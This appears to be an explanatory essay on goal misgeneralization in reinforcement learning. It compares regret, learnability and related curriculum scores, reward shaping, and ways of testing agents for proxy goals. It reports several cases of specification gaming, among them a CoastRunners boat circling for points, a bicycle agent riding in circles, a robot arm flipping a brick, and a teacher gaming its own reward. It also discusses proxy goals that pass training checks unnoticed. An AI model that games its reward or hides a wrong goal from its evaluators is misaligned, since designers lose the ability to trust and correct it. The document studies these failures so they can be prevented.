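| 1%, goal reached in the past | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10%, goal reached in the past | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50%, goal reached in the past | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that always goes right matches the first row of the table when the goal is on the left and the last row when the goal is on the right. Only true regret differs between these two situations, and a teacher can't compute it without knowing the best possible return. The other three rules give the level that could correct the agent the same score as a level it has mastered.

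A single accidental success can raise estimated regret much more than measured learnability. Suppose the agent goes left 1% of the time and the teacher samples ten attempts at a new left-hand level. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If there is exactly one, the best return is 1 and the average is 0.1, so estimated regret jumps from 0 to 0.9, while measured learnability rises only to 0.09. Estimated regret also counts old successes. An untrained agent goes left about half the time, so a level that the teacher stored early may still have a success on record after the agent has stopped going left.

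The ranking of levels matters as well as the scores. Suppose some corridors are so long that the agent reaches a right-hand goal before time runs out in only 80% of attempts. These levels have a learnability of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a left-hand level with a 1% success rate, but a true regret of 0.2, compared with 0.99. A teacher that uses learnability would therefore give the agent practice at walking faster to the right, while one that uses true regret would give it corridors with the goal on the left.

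There is still a good argument for learnability. In the earlier model of the corridor, gradient ascent changed the agent's preference at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is exactly the learnability score. A level with p = 0 has the highest possible regret, but the agent learns nothing from it until it reaches the goal by chance. Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, similarly object that regret is an upper bound on what an agent could learn from a level. They trained agents for 10,000 steps on various levels of a lunar-landing game and found that higher regret went with larger gains, but with a lot of variation. Their alternative, marginal benefit, is the return after training on a level minus the return before. Like learnability, it is 0 on a level where the agent never succeeds.

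Choosing levels by regret still helps when p is small but positive, because it gives the agent more chances to reach the goal by accident. If 1% of corridors have the goal on the left and the agent goes left 1% of the time, 1,000 random levels will produce about 0.1 successes on the left. If the teacher picks only levels with the goal on the left, 1,000 levels will produce about ten.

### Filtering a language model's prompts

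Some developers apply a success filter to prompts when training language models with reinforcement learning. If a model always chooses option A, the filter drops every shuffled question.

Now suppose the model chooses A 95% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other letters. With eight attempts, a question passes the filter 34% of the time if A is right and 13% of the time if another letter is right. Questions where A is wrong, which penalize this habit, make up 75% of the shuffled set but only about 53% of the questions that pass.

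Dropping a prompt saves computation and does no immediate harm, since GRPO can't learn about correctness from answers that all score the same. But dropping it permanently after one check is risky, because it can't return once the model's answers begin to vary. Developers could reduce this risk by retesting rejected prompts later and looking for patterns among them. In the always-A case, the correct answers to the prompts that the model always fails would include every letter except A.

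Impossible problems make such patterns harder to see. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, paired random tasks with random levels and found that only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Discarding problems the agent has never solved is sensible in that setting, but it also removes the solvable ones that a proxy-following agent always fails.

### What minimax regret guarantees

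True regret has a theorem in its favour. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret on its worst level is as small as possible, instead of the one with the highest average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, its average return is within ε of the best possible under every deployment distribution over those levels. The proof is short:

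1. As before, an agent that observes the level can be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
2. The trained policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on its worst level.
3. Its average regret in deployment can't exceed its regret on the worst level, so the average is also at most ε.

This result does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. In the corridor, "always go right" has a regret of 1 on every left-hand level, so for any ε below 1 it fails the condition whether those levels make up half of the original distribution or one in a million.

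The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The teacher must be able to produce every type of level that occurs in deployment, so if the simulator can't put the goal on the left, the guarantee doesn't cover levels where the goal is there. The reward must also be correct on the levels the teacher finds. The teacher must find the levels with the highest regret, and the learning algorithm must then reach a policy that does nearly as well as possible against them. If the teacher's levels are not the worst but always come within η of the highest regret, the guarantee still holds, with a bound on the loss of ε + η.

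A teacher that looked for the lowest return would choose impossible levels, such as a corridor with a wall in front of the goal, where "always go right" is as good as any other policy. In the experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with this kind of teacher didn't become capable on any levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns nothing on an impossible level, so the regret there is 0.

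### Robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL

The same researchers tested two practical methods that try to find high-regret levels. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, it draws new levels from the original training distribution, runs the agent on them without updating it, and estimates the agent's regret. A new level enters the store if its regret is high enough to displace another.
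2. In a replay round, it picks stored levels, mostly those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. It then updates their estimates.

Search rounds outnumbered replay rounds by about two to one. The original version of prioritized level replay trains the agent on both new and replayed levels, while the robust version trains it only on replayed ones.

After each replay round, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It then estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so they could produce more copies of a distinguishing level with different walls but could not turn an ordinary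 level into a distinguishing one.

Each method used one of two regret estimates. The first was the best return so far on the level minus the agent's current average, as in the corridor table. The second used the true best return, which a separate program calculated by solving the level. The program found the shortest path for the cheese games and compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects in Keys and Chests. A designer usually has no such program, so results with the second estimate show what these methods could do with accurate regret estimates.

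### Finding rare levels and repeating them

In each of the three gridworld games, at least some of the regret-based methods pursued the true goal even when distinguishing levels were too rare for domain randomization to do so. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels, while all the regret-based methods were robust at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return was the most successful combination and stayed robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Robust level replay with the estimated best return was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

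The researchers also recorded which levels the teacher chose. Distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the teacher's choices than of the original distribution, except in Keys and Chests with the estimated best return. This supports the theorem's explanation, because the agents improved where the teacher had found and repeated the levels that penalized the proxy.

Replay can repeat only levels that the search has already found. From the reported settings, we estimate that robust level replay evaluated roughly 3 million new levels over 200 million training steps. About 3,000 of them would be distinguishing if the share of such levels were 0.1%, but only about 30 if it were 0.001%. ACCEL can make many variations of each distinguishing level it finds, which probably explains much of its advantage. If the original distribution contains no distinguishing levels, neither method has any to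 repeat.

These results come from small gridworlds, and the extra search makes training slower. In the cheese games, each regret-based run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

### Edits that can move the cheese

In a further experiment, the researchers varied what ACCEL's edits could do. In the table, α is the share of distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

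| Effect of the edits on the type of level | Result |
|---|---|
| Always keep the type, as in the main experiments | Robust at low shares |
| Redraw the type every time, making the level distinguishing with probability α | Less robust |
| Redraw the type in about 65% of edited levels | In between |
| Choose the type without regard to α, for example by putting the cheese anywhere | Robust even when α was 0 |

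Redrawing the type every time did worse because it usually turned a rare distinguishing level back into an ordinary one. With both estimates of regret, the last variant filled its store with distinguishing levels even though the original distribution had none.

That result is encouraging, but it depends on the designer allowing edits that move the cheese. If the designer had allowed edits only to walls and starting positions, the cheese would have stayed in the corner of every maze. The designer has to let the feature that the agent mistakes for the goal vary separately from the goal, but can do this without knowing which feature it is.

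### When the best return so far is too low

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used an estimate of the best return. With only 3 chests on the distinguishing levels, an agent was unlikely to open them all quickly by luck. The best return recorded on such a level was therefore too low, so the level seemed to offer little room for improvement.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent opens 0.8 chests on average on a distinguishing level and has never opened more than one there. Ignoring discounting, its estimated regret is 0.2, although its true regret is 2.2. On an ordinary level with 3 keys and 10 chests, it opens 2 on average and has once opened 3, so its estimated and true regret are both 1, and the teacher will prefer this level.

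ACCEL suffered more from this bias than robust level replay did. The researchers suggest that its greater flexibility, which helped when the estimates were good, also let it follow bad estimates further. ACCEL did well in the same game when it used the true best return instead of an estimate, so the problem came from the estimate rather than the editing.

Estimated regret can also be too high. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that errors in estimating regret can lead a teacher to overemphasize tasks on which the agent does badly because of randomness. If the goal in a corridor gives a reward of 1 in a random half of episodes, an agent that always reaches it has a best return of 1 and an average return of 0.5. Its estimated regret stays at 0.5 although it has nothing left to learn.

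### Estimates that rely on the critic

Many methods estimate regret using the critic's predictions. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the best return so far and subtracts the critic's average prediction over the steps of the episode. Positive value loss (PVL) averages how far outcomes exceed the critic's predictions, counting any shortfall as 0.

A critic can also follow a proxy, as the CoinRun critic did. Suppose a corridor critic predicts a return of 1 regardless of where the goal is. On a left-hand level that the agent solved once in the past, MaxMC is 1 − 1 = 0, although the agent now fails every time. Subtracting the agent's measured average return instead of the critic's prediction would give 1. PVL also misses the failure, because going right and getting nothing gives a return below the prediction, and PVL counts only positive errors.

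Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in a simulation of a robot navigating with a laser range sensor. Using an agent trained with level replay and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that it also prioritized levels the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot senses so little of its surroundings.

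Their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success directly:

1. It runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels and records the success rate on each.
2. It stores the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. For the next 50 updates, it draws half of the training levels from the store and generates the other half at random. It then starts again.

SFL outperformed domain randomization, level replay and ACCEL in four environments. But training on true regret also did far better than domain randomization in the environments where the researchers could compute it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the usual estimates of regret than against regret itself. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization*, nobody has yet tested how selecting levels by learnability affects goal misgeneralization. In the corridor, the half of SFL's training levels that is chosen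 at random would still keep left-hand levels at no less than half their original share. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since used the learnability score in its own curriculum.

Rutherford and colleagues also proposed an evaluation that could expose a rare proxy failure. They run an agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, pick out the levels where it does worst, and run it on those again. If 1% of corridors have the goal on the left, an agent that always goes right succeeds in 99% of corridors but fails in all of the worst 1%. The trainer doesn't need to suspect that direction matters, though the random levels must include some with the goal on the left.

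### A score based on disappointment

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that PVL and MaxMC both favour levels where something went well, whereas a hard level is more likely to go worse than expected. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), starts from a lower bound on regret. If the environment is deterministic and the critic's values V are correct, then

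regret ≥ (largest value of r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ) over all steps t) − V(s₀)

This is because the best policy could repeat the agent's actions up to the most promising state and then do at least as well as the agent would from there. In practice, the method also compares the most promising prediction with what happened afterwards and averages the result over the episode.

This score could detect a proxy even when the critic's predictions follow the same proxy. If the corridor critic's predictions rise towards 1 as the agent walks right, and the agent then gets no reward, the gap between prediction and reward gives the left-hand level a high score. The score would fall once the critic had learned to predict failure there. But a critic can also wrongly predict success on an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. With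 that rule, MNA too can give the left-hand level a high score only after the agent has solved it by accident.

They compared the scores in 13-by-13 mazes with a key and a locked door, using eight training runs per method. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and door and walk to the goal. In a few, the door blocks the way and the agent must fetch the key first. The tests used only mazes where the door blocks the way. Level replay did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, and SFL also did poorly. Level replay with MNA did best among the methods that selected or edited random mazes.

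An agent that walks straight to the goal in these mazes lacks a skill, which explains its failure without assuming that it has a wrong goal. The teacher still has to find a rare type of level on which the usual behaviour fails, as it would if the agent had learned a proxy goal. MNA's success suggests that the agent sometimes opened the door by accident, since levels the agent had never solved scored 0. An agent that followed a proxy more consistently might not have such accidents.

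### Teachers that miss their own objective

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a second agent to estimate regret. As Li and colleagues describe it, a teacher generates levels for a protagonist, the agent we care about, and an antagonist. Each agent learns to maximize its own return, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. On an impossible level, neither agent earns anything, so the teacher gets no reward for generating it.

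The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so it may learn the same proxy. If both always go right, they both fail when the goal is on the left, and the teacher's reward is 0. The method could still reveal the proxy if the two agents happened to differ. Some maze agents with different random seeds did differ in which colours and shapes they preferred.

PAIRED's teacher can also earn a high reward with easy levels. Suppose both agents in a racing game crash on sharp bends, but the antagonist takes gentle bends a little faster. The difference in their performance is larger on gentle tracks, so the teacher will generate those, although the protagonist's true regret is much higher on sharp bends. This would be specification gaming by the teacher, because its reward only approximates the regret it is meant to maximize.

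A stronger antagonist would help. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PAIRED's antagonist can lack a learning signal, which makes its regret estimate poor. It contrasts this with FARR, a 2022 method that uses PPO to search for the best policy on every level it evaluates. But when the total amount of practice is fixed, this search leaves far fewer updates for the agent itself.

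Teachers that learn to build levels also tend to build similar ones. Mead and colleagues trained a teacher to build a whole maze before the agent entered it, and its agents did much worse than those trained by every other method, probably because the mazes were too similar. Li and colleagues found the same tendency in a teacher that maximized marginal benefit, and added a rule that favours varied levels. A teacher that keeps building similar levels might never make the one change that would show that the agent has learned a proxy goal.

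To remedy this, Mead and colleagues build the maze while the agent explores it, so the teacher generates only the parts that come into view. The teacher then gets feedback throughout the episode and can learn which choices made the level hard. Because the agent's route is partly random, the mazes also vary more. With MNA as its reward, this teacher outperformed all the other methods in the key mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17-by-17 or 21-by-21. Training took about four times as long as with level replay.

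### Choosing tasks as well as levels

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues extended robust level replay and ACCEL so that the teacher chooses the task as well as the level. Their agent receives an instruction in a formal language, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and gets a reward of 1 for completing it. The teacher stores pairs of tasks and levels with high estimated regret. In the ACCEL version, it can edit the task or the level. If the agent completes only part of a task, the teacher can turn the completed part into an easier task or start a new level from the point where the agent stopped.

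Both versions did far better than domain randomization, which solved almost none of a large sample of random problems. Only 2.7% of the original pairs were solvable, so much of the benefit came from filtering out the impossible ones.

A teacher can also separate goals by changing the task. An agent that always goes to the red square will succeed whenever that is the instruction, however much the rooms vary. It will fail if the teacher changes the instruction to "go to a blue square" and leaves the level unchanged. The researchers measured how many problems the agents solved but did not test for such proxies, so it is unknown whether this kind of teacher would find these changes.

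### Regularities that generated levels lose

Random generation removes misleading patterns, but it can also remove useful ones. People seldom ask a robot to open a red door in a building without doors, but sampling requests independently of levels often produces such combinations. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also describe a sampler that generates requests mentioning only objects present in the level. This makes more problems solvable, though some remain impossible, for example because the key is out of reach.

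Losing a useful regularity matters most when the agent has to guess. Suppose the agent can't see which end of the corridor has the goal, and in deployment the goal is on the right 90% of the time. Always going right earns 0.9 on average. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret earns only 0.5, because it goes to each end half the time. Favouring either end would raise its regret when the goal is at the other.

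*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* extends its theorem to such cases by adding a term g to the permitted loss, equal to the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. In the hidden corridor, g is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is the amount the minimax policy loses. The researchers suggest a refinement, based on 2024 work by Beukman and colleagues, that would keep reducing regret on other levels once the worst case can't improve. That could help on levels the agent can tell apart from the worst ones, but not in this corridor, where both levels look the same.

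"Always go right" is therefore a harmful proxy when the agent can see the goal, but it is the best available policy when the agent can't. A regret-maximizing teacher discourages it in both cases.

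## Whether choosing situations is safer than shaping the reward

Instead of using a curriculum, a designer can guide the agent with extra rewards. This method has a longer record of failures. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

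For example, suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, reaching it earns 1, and each metre closer earns 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a straight ride earns 11. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it the same distance away on the other half, without penalty. Each lap earns about 0.6, so 19 laps earn more than riding straight to the goal. If the agent lost 0.01 for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based.

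### Rewards for picking up a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never achieve this, so the researchers rewarded partial progress. In the full version of the reward, each step could earn:

- up to 0.125 for having the fingers close to the first brick
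- 0.25 for holding that brick at least 3 cm above the table
- between 0.25 and 0.5 for holding it closer to the second brick
- 1 for having the bricks stacked

While designing these terms, they ran into several unexpected failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. This is the flipped-block example in Krakovna and colleagues' collection.

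In a third failure, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the values above, an arm that holds the brick next to the stacking site for all 150 steps of an episode earns at most 75, while the arms that stacked reliably averaged over 100. If the failed version used similar values, holding the brick was not the best policy, unlike the bicycle's circling. An extra reward can therefore keep an agent from learning the intended policy even when that policy still scores highest.

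### Five differences

The table compares shaping by an arbitrary extra reward with a curriculum that uses a correct reward.

| | Extra reward | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unwanted policy score above the intended one in training? | Yes | It can tie with the best policy but not beat it, if the agent can observe the level |
| Does the training score reveal the failure? | The total may not, but the original reward usually does | Only if training includes distinguishing levels |
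| When does the failure appear? | Usually in training | Possibly not until deployment |
| How does the designer repair it? | Correct or remove the extra reward and retrain | Add distinguishing levels and continue training |
| What must the designer know in advance? | How an agent could earn the extra reward without doing the task | Which features to vary, and what the correct reward is when they vary |

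In the racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average. The researchers hadn't added these points as shaping, but used the game's own score and assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. But as with the bicycle, points for partial progress were worth more than the finish.

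This agent looked like an excellent racer by score alone, but counting finished races would have shown the problem, as counting arrivals would have for the circling bicycle. The designer of a shaped reward can usually make such a check on the training levels, because the original reward is still available and the agent is failing to earn it. A mouse that seeks the corner in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner earns the full original reward, so recording that reward separately doesn't help.

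Fixes can fail with either method. Correcting an extra reward may give the agent a new way to exploit it, as the variety of failures with the brick suggests. Adding levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal works only if the agent still explores enough to discover what is rewarded in them.

The methods also need different information. Popov and colleagues note that their shaping terms depend on the positions of the bricks, and measuring those on a real robot would require extra equipment. To start the arm partway through the task, they needed suitable starting states, which a designer can define by hand or obtain from a human demonstrator or an earlier agent.

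### What more training does

The strongest argument for curricula is that a better learning algorithm is more likely to find the exploit in a badly chosen bonus, because the exploit scores highest. For example, the mouse that got a flat bonus for each step towards the cheese scored highest by pacing back and forth.

With a correct reward, better training helps the agent learn the intended goal, as long as some levels penalize pursuing the proxy. In the dish experiment, for example, much longer training partly made up for a shortage of such levels. A curriculum can make them more common without creating a new reward to exploit.

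If no training level is distinguishing, this argument fails. Further training makes the agent better at getting to the corner, the score stays perfect, and the designer has no reason to intervene. The failure first appears when somebody moves the cheese out of the corner, which does little harm in a simulator but could do real harm in deployment. Langosco and colleagues argue that such a failure may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

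An agent that exploits a bonus is also capable, so the methods differ mainly in when the designer discovers the failure. A curriculum is safer if the designer can produce situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal and reward the agent correctly in them. Otherwise, a crude bonus that fails visibly in training may do less harm than a correct reward that teaches the wrong goal unnoticed. But an agent trained with reward shaping can both exploit the bonus and learn the wrong goal. For example, it may still learn to seek the corner if it trains in mazes where the target is always there.

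### A safe bonus leaves the tie in place

Potential-based shaping is a harder test for curricula than arbitrary bonuses are. Like a curriculum, it prevents an unwanted policy from outscoring the intended one, as long as the designer handles the ends of episodes properly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the theorem behind it as preserving the whole set of optimal policies, so policies that tie for the best return before shaping still tie afterwards.

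Suppose the potential is −0.1 times the number of steps to the cheese. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, this always equals −0.1 times the number of steps to the corner, so the extra rewards contain no information about whether the designer wanted the mouse to reach the cheese or the corner. The shaping may help the mouse learn faster, but which of the two goals it learns still depends on the network's own biases.

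Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes the role of the potential clearer. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s, and correct it after each step in proportion to an error. With potential-based shaping, that error for a step from s to s′ is

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which we can rearrange as

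r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The second line is the error of a learner that gets no shaping rewards but whose estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state. If that learner starts with these higher estimates, it makes the same corrections as the shaped learner throughout training. Potential-based shaping therefore works like initial guesses about which states are valuable.

Such shaping might at least speed up the correction of a proxy when a distinguishing level does occur. Suppose the corridor agent that always goes right is on a level with the goal on the left, and the potential is higher nearer the goal and 0 at both ends of the corridor, where the episode stops. A step left now earns more than a step right, which seems to give the agent immediate evidence that it's going the wrong way.

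That help doesn't last. As long as the agent never reaches the goal, its shaped return from any square s is −Φ(s), because the other terms cancel. Once the critic has learned this, a chance step left to s′ followed by the usual walk right is worth

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ · [−Φ(s′)] = −Φ(s)

The critic already predicted exactly this, so the learning algorithm doesn't make the step left more likely. The shaping can steer the agent left only while the critic's estimates are still inaccurate. After that, the agent has to reach the goal by chance to learn that it's worth going there, just as it would without shaping.

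### When the reward is wrong on rare levels

A curriculum can't correct a wrong reward. If a robot arm is rewarded for a brick's height but the program measures that height from the wrong point, flipping the brick earns the same reward even when the curriculum starts the arm close to it. Starting there may even help the arm discover the trick sooner.

The more serious problem is a reward that is correct on common levels and wrong on rare ones. Suppose a programmer builds mazes with the cheese in the top right corner and writes the reward as "1 for reaching the top right square". Tests on these mazes don't reveal the error. When a curriculum later moves the cheese, the mouse still gets a perfect score for going to the corner, so the levels that should have corrected the proxy goal reinforce it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes the reward is reliable on levels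 that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such edge cases.

Teachers that choose levels by regret can magnify these errors, because they calculate regret from the reward as written. Suppose the flat bonus that makes pacing worthwhile applies in only one maze in 1,000. In that maze, a mouse that fetches the cheese earns 2.6 when it could earn 5.0 by pacing, so its regret is 2.4. A teacher that measures regret accurately will keep selecting this maze until the mouse learns to pace. Under domain randomization, the same error would appear in only 0.1% of levels and might have little effect.

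Regret is therefore risky when the reward has a rare error, for the same reason that it is useful against a rare proxy failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. In the meantime, a designer could look for errors by checking the reward first on the levels the teacher selects most often, because a mistake there would do the most damage.

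### Both methods on the same robot task

Designers often combine shaping with a choice of starting states. Popov and colleagues did so in the brick task, but they also solved it without shaping, so of the studies discussed here, theirs comes closest to directly comparing the two methods. They trained ten arms in each condition. In one set of conditions the arms began with both bricks on the table, and in a second set they sometimes began with the first brick already in the gripper.

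| Reward | Both bricks on the table | Sometimes with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Slowly learned to grasp | Some arms learned to stack |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp sooner but did not stack | Better results |
| All terms, including distance | Learned to stack | Learned faster and more reliably |

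They then used only the reward for stacking and started each episode somewhere along the path of a controller they had already trained. All ten arms learned to stack reliably within 1 million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. Learning the full task from scratch with shaping took up to 10 million. A good choice of starting states therefore replaced the shaping terms.

The figure of 1 million steps understates what the curriculum required, because the method depends on having a controller that can already do at least part of the task. These training episodes were also shorter, at 50 steps instead of 150. The starting states all came from that controller's usual behavior, such as the way it grips the brick, so they might contain misleading correlations of their own.

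The researchers measured how quickly the arms learned and how reliably they stacked. In the final tests, arms completed the full task from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. But the researchers didn't test whether arms trained by either method had learned a proxy goal, so the results are better evidence about efficiency than about safety.

An experiment could compare the safety of these methods in the cheese mazes, with the cheese almost always in the corner during training. One group of mice would train with the flat bonus, one with a potential-based bonus, one with a starting point that gradually moves away from the cheese, and one with no help. All groups would practice the same amount and then be tested in the same mazes with the cheese moved. We would expect the flat bonus to cause pacing during training. The other groups could all look successful in training and still run to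 the corner in the test, since neither the potential nor the starting point separates the cheese from the corner.

### Testing for a proxy goal

A designer using either method can look for a proxy before deployment. The simplest precaution is to record the original reward separately from any shaping terms, which exposes agents like the circling bicycle. The designer has to change the levels to find proxies that earn the full original reward.

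It helps to move one feature at a time and measure both the return on the true goal and the return the agent would have earned if the suspected proxy had been the reward. For the corner-seeking mouse, the designer would move only the cheese and count visits to the cheese and to the corner.

| True return | Proxy return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
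| Low | High | The agent pursues the suspected proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent has lost its skill or pursues some other proxy |
| High | High | This level does not separate the two goals for this agent |

An agent can reach a goal by accident, which makes these results harder to interpret, so Langosco and colleagues also counted how often their CoinRun agent hit an invisible coin. If the designer moves two features together, either could have caused a failure. We also learn more from several separate tests than from a single test. Research on inferring a reward function from behaviour has the same difficulty, because many reward functions can explain one set of actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* cites work from 2017 and 2021 in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced that ambiguity.

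The designer should keep some distinguishing levels out of training and score them separately. If an agent fails on 5% of these levels, testing it on 59 of them has about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If only one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, a random test set would need about 59,000 levels to include 59 of them, so building them deliberately is far more efficient. The held-out set should also include situations unlike those used for the repair, since a habit can survive there, as the always-A habit sometimes did outside maths.

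### Reading the policy

All of these tests depend on someone suspecting the right feature. If the policy is simple enough, the designer can instead read it to see what the agent responds to. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which uses PPO to train a decision tree instead of the usual policy network. Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no test of a single observation, and the end of each path gives an action. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees averaged about 50 nodes.

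They tried the method on DistShift, a small gridworld with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. The agent sees the 3-by-3 grid of squares around it, so a typical question in the tree is whether a certain square contains lava. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had only learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It hadn't learned to find the goal or to go around lava.

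Marton and colleagues then put the goal and the lava in random places, and the agent got stuck. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but their designers would have needed a test like this to discover the problem. After retraining with domain randomization, the agent used a new decision tree that identified the goal, walked into it, and solved the randomized levels.

The researchers describe the original failure as goal misgeneralization. The tree partly supports that reading, because following the wall worked only while it led to the goal. But an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing anything, and moving the lava could have stopped it even if the goal had stayed in the corner. Moving only the goal would be a better test. If the agent still followed the wall to the empty corner, that would be much clearer evidence that it had learned the wrong goal.

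A more common way to get a readable policy is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its actions, but the tree may not behave like the network. Across the tasks in the study, this conversion caused a large drop in reward. SYMPOL avoided the drop because it trained the tree directly. But in DistShift, the converted trees scored 0.952 and 0.954, about the same as the network's 0.951. These similar scores don't show that a tree and the network would act alike after the goal moved.

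Readable policies can also perform worse. In a lunar-landing task, SYMPOL's average return was −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. Each test in its decision tree checks a single observation, which is easy to understand when the observation is a square containing a wall or lava. For an agent that sees a game as an image, each test would check the value of one pixel, and a person reading the tree would struggle to tell whether the agent was looking for the coin.
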